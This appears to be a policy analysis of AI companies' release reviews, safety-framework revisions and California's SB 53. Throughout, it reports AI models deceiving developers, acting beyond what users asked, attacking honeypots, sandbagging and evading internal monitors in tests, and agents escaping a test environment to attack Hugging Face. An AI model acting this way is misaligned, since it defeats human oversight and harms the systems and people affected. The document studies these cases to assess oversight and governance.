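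Some of the new practice was stricter than Version 2, which did not, for example, require OpenAI to monitor every use of a Critical model with tools. But a company that writes a standard when it already has a model to release will find it hard to set a standard that the model fails. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by writing the standard in 2025, when it had no Critical model to sell.

None of the three accounts gives the dates of the two-week pause or lists the Astra work that continued after 7 August. They also omit the full Critical standard, the date OpenAI adopted it, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the name of the person who accepted the residual risk. A short record of these details could settle most of the remaining doubt.

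### How strong was the case for releasing Astra?

OpenAI had little doubt about Astra's ability to attack software. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and found and used two unreported flaws during it. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer it was running on.

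The evidence for the safeguards was weaker, though it showed a large improvement. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who could try ten times, with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success each time, would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches high-risk accounts more closely, partly to catch people who keep trying. These other layers have to provide most of the protection against a determined attacker.

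OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed honeypots nearby, which were tempting security systems that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards switched off, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. But a limited number of tests cannot show that the behaviour never occurs. If a model makes no such attempt in 100 tests, its true rate could still be about 3 per cent.

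OpenAI's restrictions on access reduced the risk that remained. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber features. Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, would follow. Monitors could also stop a task that looked unauthorised. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, so it accepted a worse product for some paying customers. These restrictions are examples of two exception controls, limited scope and substitute safeguards.

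### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next hold was simpler and probably cost more. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. The model also did more than users had asked without checking for instructions, according to Ray (2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

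This is better evidence of restraint than the Astra slowdown, because OpenAI held back a planned product shortly before its launch. Beaumont called the decision a delay, but Ray reported that OpenAI would not release the model.

The fault seems to have been connected to the improvement OpenAI wanted. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Beaumont adds that it had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Trying another method is useful when a program crashes, but dangerous when the model is blocked because the user has not given permission.

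Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Good results for one version are therefore weak evidence about the next, even when the name suggests a minor update. If OpenAI had treated GPT-6.1 as a small change already covered by Astra's Safeguards Report, it could have skipped some of the review and might have found the deception only after customers did. The case is an argument against letting a product team decide that an update is too small to test.

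OpenAI could also afford this hold more easily than most. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. A company that holds back an upgrade keeps selling the previous version. If GPT-6 Astra brought in $100 million a week and GPT-6.1 would have brought in $110 million, a six-week hold would cost $60 million, not the full $660 million. The cost would rise sharply if a rival released something much better during the hold and customers began to leave.

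In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. The release alone does not show that the hold fixed the problem. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance group at Oxford, warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault does not necessarily remove the fault's cause (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). The most convincing evidence of a fix would be results for both models on tests that engineers had not used while repairing the fault.

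### Anthropic's limited release and its case against a pause

In April 2026, several months before OpenAI slowed Astra, Anthropic held back the general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organisations and Anthropic's own staff could still use it.

Security specialists disagreed about how much such limits achieve. Stanislav Fort, head of the security company Aisle, told Axios that a restricted release makes more sense if the worry is a model's ability to write new attacks rather than its ability to find flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that widely available models could already find some flaws. Another specialist compared staggered releases to how security companies disclose flaws, telling the software's maker first so that it has time to prepare a fix.

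The comparison shows why a delay can be useful even if the model never changes, since defenders can use the extra weeks to repair their systems. But unlike a disclosed flaw, which needs one repair, a model can keep finding new flaws after its general release. The benefit therefore depends on how much defenders repair during the delay and whether a rival releases a similar model before they finish. OpenAI's plan for Astra's cyber features followed the same pattern, giving access to testers first and other defenders later.

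Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that Astra might be the first model a frontier company had publicly slowed because of its cyber abilities. That is plausible for development, but the release of Mythos had already been held back for the same reason.

According to Axios, Anthropic argued in August against pausing. It said that its safeguards, as long as staff followed them, prevented the misaligned behaviour that might make a pause necessary.

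That condition is the weak point. Anthropic's models had recently gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. They had not escaped from a closed environment, as OpenAI's had, because Anthropic had accidentally given them internet access. That mistake supports the company's claim that the models did not defeat its containment, but it also shows how a good safeguard can fail through ordinary error. A safety argument should include an estimate of how often that happens.

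Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued that pacing means a company gives itself enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than delaying for a fixed period. By that test, a company with strong protections could rightly carry on while one with weaker protections stopped. OpenAI's pause is then evidence both that it was willing to stop and that its research environment had needed repairs. Counting holds would be a poor way to rank companies, because the one with the most might be the most cautious or the least prepared.

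Anthropic did not object to every delay, as its own six-week hold in November showed.

### New requirements for training and release

On the day OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1, it published guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines contain several controls that the *Preparedness Framework* lacks for releases. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, describes a procedure in which the training team first writes its case. Another employee then looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. Finally, senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training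 also pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time.

The dissenting report guards against the kind of one-sided justification that NASA accepted for its waivers. The veto is an even bigger change, because the Safety Advisory Group cannot veto releases. All the reviewers still work for OpenAI, although the guidelines give auditors and the board's Safety and Security Committee access to the documents. In September, OpenAI was introducing the practices internally and had not yet written the framework that would codify them.

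The account of its controls OpenAI published in November is broader. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment before internal use, and adds protections against large-scale misuse after release. Training runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

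The system takes 35 seconds to respond once someone has decided to use it, but under the August monitoring rules that decision could take 30 minutes. A fast-moving model could do a lot in that time, so the automatic stop probably adds more protection than the quick switch.

### Why the companies held back

OpenAI presented its holds as safety judgements, and its actions support this better than its announcements do. It restricted its own researchers, accepted that monitoring would use a lot of computing power, and kept some experiments on hold even after it had judged Astra ready for customers. A company interested only in its reputation could have announced stricter tests without changing its training. The GPT-6.1 hold also became public through a newspaper report, which makes it less likely that OpenAI staged it for publicity.

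The July breach nevertheless explains much of the timing. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach. But OpenAI later said that it had paused reinforcement learning because of the breach. Responding to an incident is also a safety judgement, and this one was sensible because the breach exposed weaknesses that OpenAI's earlier reviews had not led it to fix. The worry is that a release might go ahead when there is no such warning. If a company stops only after something has gone wrong, its review has failed at least once before each hold.

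Government attention gave both companies another reason for caution. They faced a voluntary federal review whose details had not been published, and OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 hold the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing alone is weak evidence of political influence, because the Wall Street Journal's report may have determined when OpenAI confirmed the hold. OpenAI's restraint was also politically useful. On 9 September, days after Astra's release, the company announced that it would campaign for international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop, a case it could make more convincingly after recently slowing down itself.

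Pressure from employees probably mattered as well. By mid-August, OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety or alignment teams. Andrew Freedman of Fathom predicted that more would leave without a pause, but nobody can test that prediction. Employees can also influence a decision by presenting evidence. Beaumont reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 over concerns its own researchers had raised.

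The coming share sales could have encouraged executives either to launch early or to hold back. Investors pay more for a company whose products are ahead, but they would pay much less after a disaster, and a company about to list its shares has little time to recover from one. That risk gives executives a selfish reason to hold back a model whose faults customers would notice quickly, but less reason to slow a risky internal experiment, which investors may never hear about. OpenAI did slow internal experiments, so the share sale cannot be the whole explanation.

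All of these pressures were present at once, and only two companies were involved, so the cases cannot show how much each pressure mattered. The holds also lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if safety work took much longer. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of future efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

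Companies have more reason to announce that they delayed a model than that they skipped a review, because only the delay earns them some goodwill. Some holds also stay hidden, because outsiders may not notice when a company misses a launch date it never announced. The ratio of known holds to known shortcuts is therefore weak evidence of how often either happens.

Barez welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield went further and argued that governments should set enforceable limits, because AI companies' talk of slowing down had produced little change. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was plainly right to withhold the model, but noted that the company had not released enough information to show how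 likely the model was to cause harm. An outside reviewer would need the planned launch date, the results that stopped it and the conditions for lifting the hold. The company should write down those conditions before it begins repairs, because otherwise it can decide afterwards that whatever it fixed was enough.

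## What counts of policy changes show

Anyone can collect the published versions of a safety framework and compare them line by line, whereas reporters and lawyers uncover individual releases partly by chance. Comparing versions reveals only rule changes, which are one way to release a model sooner, but it covers them far more completely than news reports do.

### Tracing 710 commitments

In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how many of these changes a reader could learn about from the company itself. Zhu collected the frameworks of twelve developers and whatever each had published to explain its revisions, such as a changelog or a blog post. Five developers had published only one version. From the other seven, Zhu took twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, including new ones.

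Zhu calls a change material if it alters at least one of six things about a commitment: what it covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses, or what must follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", but not if it begins with "for example", because the rule then still covers the dropped item.

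Zhu then sorted the material changes by what a reader of the company's own account would learn:

- A change is announced if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. OpenAI's 2025 changelog did this for its marginal-risk clause.
- It is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so every twelve, which it described as "adjusting" the timing.
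- It is silent if the account does not point even to the group. OpenAI's changelog left out the footnote that usually exempts models derived from a less dangerous one.

If a company makes M material changes, of which P are partly announced and S are silent, then:

strict silent rate = (S + P) / M

lenient silent rate = S / M

Suppose a company makes 50 material changes, of which it announces 18, partly announces 17 and does not announce 15. The strict rate of unannounced changes includes the partly announced ones, so it is (15 + 17)/50, or 64 per cent. The lenient rate excludes them, so it is 15/50, or 30 per cent.

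Zhu found the same rates. Companies had published some account of 392 material changes, of which 252 were silent on the strict reading and 118 on the lenient one. For about a third of the changes, a reader would know roughly where to look but would have to compare the two texts to find out what had changed.

The rates depend partly on how finely the researcher divides the text. If a company loosens three related promises and mentions only one of the changes, a researcher who counts each promise separately finds two silent changes, while one who treats them as a single promise finds none. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

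### More weakening, less clearly announced

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings. Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the share to 70 per cent.

The 75 per cent figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of them counted as strengthenings, weakenings would make up 48 per cent of the total. Counting them all this way is probably too generous, since a new commitment may promise very little, but the 75 per cent figure still does not show that frameworks became weaker overall, let alone 75 per cent weaker. The count also gives every commitment the same weight, so deleting a promise to pause counts the same as halving the frequency of a meeting.

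Companies announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Companies were therefore about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but vaguer about the weakenings they did mention.

Zhu considers two explanations. The first is structural secrecy, which Vaughan used to explain the Challenger launch. In a specialised organisation, nobody sees every deviation, so the people who write a changelog miss some. That could explain why accounts are incomplete, but not why they are less clear about changes that weaken a policy. The second, which Zhu thinks fits the pattern, is that organisations present formal rules to outsiders while acting somewhat differently. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide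 the changes, because the people who write a changelog may just be enthusiastic about what they have added.

The companies differed considerably. The table combines Zhu's results for each one.

| Company | Revisions traced | Material changes | New commitments | Weakenings among changes to existing commitments | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 165 | 48 | 88% | 62% | 24% |
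| Google DeepMind | 2 | 59 | 19 | 59% | 63% | 27% |
| Meta | 1 | 81 | 57 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 21 | 8 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
| Naver | 1 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 71% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 42 | 10 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
| xAI | 4 | 88 | 22 | 65% | No account | No account |

xAI has no silent rate because it never published an account of its changes, so it was less open than any company with a high rate. In June 2026, for example, it replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general test of whether risk was acceptable, and did not explain why. Google fully announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings but none of its 23 weakenings.

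Anthropic is more open than the table suggests. It has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five other revisions, which Zhu left out of the rates because nothing in them is hidden. But it did not publish a marked-up copy of version 3.0, its largest revision. Although it published about 14,000 words explaining that version, 58 of the 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading.

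In one of its earlier silent changes, in October 2024, Anthropic replaced a promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account. Until February 2026, Anthropic still promised to pause training in some circumstances. The pause commitment therefore weakened in two steps, and only the second drew much attention.

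Companies sometimes changed a framework without giving it a new version number. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its February framework with a file that had the same label but a narrower scope. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones, and the replacement dropped the word "match". Zhu's rates do not include replacements like this.

Longer explanations did not clearly help readers find the changes. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to have lower silent rates, but the pattern is weak because there were only eight revisions to compare. Zhu recommends that companies list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy does most of this automatically, though readers still have to work out which edits matter.

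### How far to trust the coding

The study's main weakness is that nobody but Zhu independently checked the coding. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Zhu, who had designed the rules and held the hypothesis, decided the disputed cases. Claude models also did the repeat coding that tested reliability. They may share the same blind spots, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study.

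Two of these models each recoded a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced it, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

The lenient rate was 53 per cent until Zhu re-examined the disputed codes and reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced, which cut it to 30 per cent. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The finding that companies fail to identify most changes clearly is therefore fairly secure, but the share they omit completely is much less certain.

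The difference between weakenings and strengthenings appears in seven of the eight revisions with an account, but it needs some caution because some of these revisions contain very few strengthenings, and OpenAI's has only two. Zhu also had no comparison with other industries, so it is unclear whether 64 per cent is unusually high for a technical standard.

### Scores against 65 criteria

A company can weaken a strict policy and still have a better one than a rival that never promised much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed how good the policies were rather than how they had changed. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis,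 treatment and governance.

On each criterion, a framework that did not mention the practice scored 0 per cent, one with a moderately detailed commitment scored 50, and an exemplary one scored 100. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others reviewed them. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

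The overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent and a median of 18 per cent. The benchmark describes what older industries would expect, not what AI companies can already do, so the scores should not be read as exam marks. It is more useful to compare them with the 54 per cent that a hypothetical company would score if it adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting their competitors' best commitments.

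Companies had the most room to improve in governance, where the median score was 20 per cent and the best existing commitments combined would score 75. They were fairly clear about how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent, but much less clear about who could challenge the decision. Eight scored nothing for having a senior risk officer and seven scored nothing for internal audit. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for its advisory group but only 50 for that group's power to challenge management, partly because leaders can decide without it. No company promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

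Companies did even worse at stating how much risk they would accept, with none scoring above 22 per cent. A complete statement would combine a probability with an amount of harm, such as less than a 1 per cent chance each year of causing more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but does not state what chance of it would be acceptable. Without a stated limit, exceptions are hard to judge. If a company cuts two weeks from a review and estimates that the risk of severe harm has doubled, an outsider still cannot tell whether the risk exceeds what the company would accept.

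The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with good practices but a short policy scores badly, and one that ignores its impressive policy scores well. Sixteen of the 65 top scores went to companies outside the leading five. Smaller developers may have better ideas about governance, but Stelling and colleagues point out that they may also find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI also helped write the framework of one such company, G42, which came third.

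The assessment predates Anthropic's version 3.0, so its first place says nothing about the current policy.

### A current index and its trend

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written policies. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including testing, safety incidents, whistleblowing rules and research. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, converts the letter grades to a scale from 0 to 4.3.

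Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. All three had scored slightly higher in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, published in December 2025. Of the eight companies in both editions, seven scored lower than before and Meta scored higher, and the average for the eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39. DeepSeek's and xAI's scores fell most, so the trend looks more like a widening gap between companies than a general collapse.

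Changes in the grading may explain part of the fall. The July edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer. For the first time, xAI did not return the institute's survey, which left the reviewers with less evidence. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect OpenAI's slowdown of Astra or the holds that followed.

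Risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside testing before launch, is the graded area closest to release review. Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades for it both fell from B to C+. But Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, even though the reviewers criticised the company for withdrawing its pause commitment. By Zhu's count, the revision that withdrew this commitment weakened the framework in 56 places and strengthened it in four. The two results are compatible because the reviewers graded the whole framework while Zhu counted changes to individual promises, but neither is a complete measure of safety.

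Transparency about AI models also seems to have declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the researchers changed the criteria that year, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

### Why a weaker text is weak evidence of haste

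Competition could explain many of the changes Zhu found. A company that expects a close race has a reason to remove fixed testing intervals, soften promises to pause and give executives more discretion. But at least two other causes would produce similar changes in the text.

A company may change its policy because it has learned something. If it finds a better test, it may delete several promises about the old one, and a researcher may count each deletion as a weakening. Stelling and colleagues saw xAI and Google loosen their wording during the study, and concluded that outsiders could not easily tell sensible adaptation from lower standards when companies did not explain the changes.

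The other is legal caution. Once a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to change "will" to "may", even if the engineers work as before. They may also move a promise into a separate compliance document, as Anthropic did with its security audits. Zhu counted eight such moves among the 230 weakenings.

The timing of a framework revision also does not show whether competition prompted it, because AI companies launch models so often that many revisions will fall close to a launch by chance. OpenAI adopted the second version of its framework the day before it released o3, which looks suspicious but could be a coincidence. If competitors released 20 important models a year at random times, about 56 per cent of all framework revisions would fall within a week of one of those launches, even if no company ever revised its rules in response to a competitor.

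None of these studies observed a release decision, which is a more basic problem. A company can test for longer than its rules require, or ignore the rules. Anthropic weakened its written commitments in February 2026 but delayed a model by six weeks in November. OpenAI did not change its rules when its staff had about a week to test GPT-4o, or when it continued some work on Astra despite a rule that appeared to require a halt. A count of policy changes would include Anthropic's February change but miss the other three events.

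### The records that would help

Companies already hold most of the data that could show whether competition shortens reviews. The most useful data would be the number of testing days planned and completed for each release, and the date of every schedule change. Comparing planned with completed days for each release is better than comparing one model with another, because a minor update needs less testing than a new frontier model.

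Suppose a company reviewed 20 models in two years, and a competitor brought forward a launch during ten of those reviews. If the company cut an average of nine days from those ten reviews and one day from the others, competition would be a likely cause. An analyst would still need to check whether staff had dropped tests or merely automated them. The analyst could also count the serious flaws that users found after each release to help judge whether the lost days mattered.

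Companies could also publish the number of exceptions staff requested, the number executives granted and on what grounds, and whether each one ended on time. Low numbers could be a bad sign if managers had stopped asking for permission.

To show how much influence its safety staff have, a company would need to report both how often its review group advised against a release and how often the chief executive went ahead anyway. If it published only the second number, a zero could mean either that the chief executive always followed the group's advice or that the group never objected.

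None of this would require a company to reveal how to misuse its models, and the company could delay publication to protect its launch plans. Outsiders would still need a way to check the figures, especially those for bypasses. A company's computers normally log when users first gain access to a model, so an auditor could compare that time with the date on the signed approval and find any release that was approved late or not at all.

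## What laws and governments require, permit and hurry

Since 1 January 2026, an AI company that breaks its own release rules may also be breaking the law in California. Before then, it answered only to its staff, board and critics. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A shortened review therefore becomes a legal matter if the company's published framework does not allow it, or if the company omits a required report or misleads the public about what it did.

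### What SB 53 requires

The act's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Each company's framework must describe how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside testers and protects unreleased models. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively within the company. The act does not set danger thresholds, and leaves the company to decide who approves a release and how long the tests last.

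A company must publish a report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the risk assessments that the company's framework called for, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps the company took to follow the framework. A system card can serve as this report.

Some of the late reports of 2025 would have broken this rule, assuming the models were large enough. xAI could not now release a model like Grok 4 and publish its results six weeks later. Calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" would help Google only if the main purpose of the release was to develop or evaluate the model, which is hard to argue about a chatbot that anyone can use for free. The act also defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, so a company cannot avoid the duty just by deciding that a large model is not at the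 frontier.

If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the act does not require it to wait before relying on the change. Northlake, the imaginary company that wanted to release its model Heron three weeks early, could amend its framework on Monday, release Heron on Tuesday and publish the amendment four weeks later. Until then, outsiders would compare the release with a rule that no longer applied.

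The table applies the act to Northlake's four options, assuming that the company and the model are both large enough.

| What Northlake does | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The chief executive signs a waiver that the framework allows | Lawful, if the release report is complete and accurate |
| The product team opens access without a required approval | Breach of the framework |
| A manager calls Heron a minor update | Depends largely on the framework, which must explain when a modification is substantial enough to need a report |
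| The company amends the framework first | Lawful, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |

The penalty for a breach depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The Legislature cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill. If a week's delay costs a company $10 million, skipping two weeks of tests saves it $20 million, or $19 million after paying the maximum penalty for one violation. Bad publicity and other lawsuits may deter the company more than the penalty does.

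The act is weaker on internal use, where a company can take risks without launching anything. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internal models public.

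Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An episode like the July attack on Hugging Face does not automatically qualify.

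### Protection for people who report a bypass

Staff exposed many of the known cases of shortened review, so protecting staff who report problems may do more to expose bypassed controls than the fine does to prevent them. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports.

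The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the act. The second ground is more useful here because failing to follow the framework breaks the act, so an employee who sees a model go live without a required signature does not have to show that the model is dangerous.

If an employee proves that making a report contributed to their punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. OpenAI's board might have learned about Microsoft's unapproved test in India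 through a channel like this.

The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product manager ordered to skip the review may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility, and legislators also removed contractors.

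"Illusion" seems too strong a word for employees' protection, because SB 53 leaves in place an older state law that protects employees more generally when they report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. The criticism is fairer for contractors, who may see test results as early as staff do, and for employees outside the safety teams who notice a danger that breaks no rule. The new protection also doesn't cover talking to journalists, which is how the public learned of most of the rushed reviews at OpenAI and Google.

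### The dispute over a coding model

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the company had promised protections at that level against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

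OpenAI replied that it needed these protections only if a model with High cyber ability could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It had explained this reading in the model's safety report. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and disagreed. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of such autonomy and was relying on proxy tests and expert judgement.

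The Midas Project's best point was that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. OpenAI may well have intended the rule to mean what it later said. But if a company can decide what a rule means on the day it releases a model, it can make a doubtful launch compliant without amending the rule.

### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project made a second complaint about a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. OpenAI presents it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It describes four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For most of them, it defines three tiers of increasing danger.

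*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for its major releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations that year. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under the *Preparedness Framework* and published the results, and it said the newer document explains how its practices meet legal requirements.

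That reply works fairly well for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical, and the governance framework's third cyber tier closely follows that level, so any reader could work out the missing label.

It works much less well for loss of control, which the *Preparedness Framework* does not assess as a separate category, according to the Midas Project. A model reaches the second tier if it has roughly the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection" across various evaluation methods. According to Astra's system card, the model could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when they asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI noted that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that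 Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

OpenAI did not publish a judgement on whether "sometimes" amounts to "reliably". Assigning a tier would have required it to make and defend that judgement, so the missing tier matters more than a missing label normally would. OpenAI had revised the system card on three dates by 29 September, and its list of changes does not mention tiers.

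The complaint is less certain as a matter of law. In its framework, OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It set no tiers for manipulation, so it could hardly have assigned one. But it also wrote that it reviews each category's tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If it did so for Astra, SB 53 required it to summarise the assessment and its result at release. Otherwise, it needs to explain why assigning a tier was inappropriate or impracticable for the most capable model it had widely released.

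### What the state has done

California has acted against OpenAI over a different matter, the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November.

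The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. Hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored earlier signs that they had escaped. The complaint blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. It also states that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

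The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those older laws may suit the case better because they do not depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, and because Bonta is asking for an injunction, which, unlike a $1 million fine, could change how OpenAI tests its models.

Florida had already taken a similar route when its attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company had launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable. Lawsuits like these can challenge a rushed launch even if it broke none of the company's own rules, but they come after the damage, and a company cannot easily predict what a court will require.

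### When the company writes the rule

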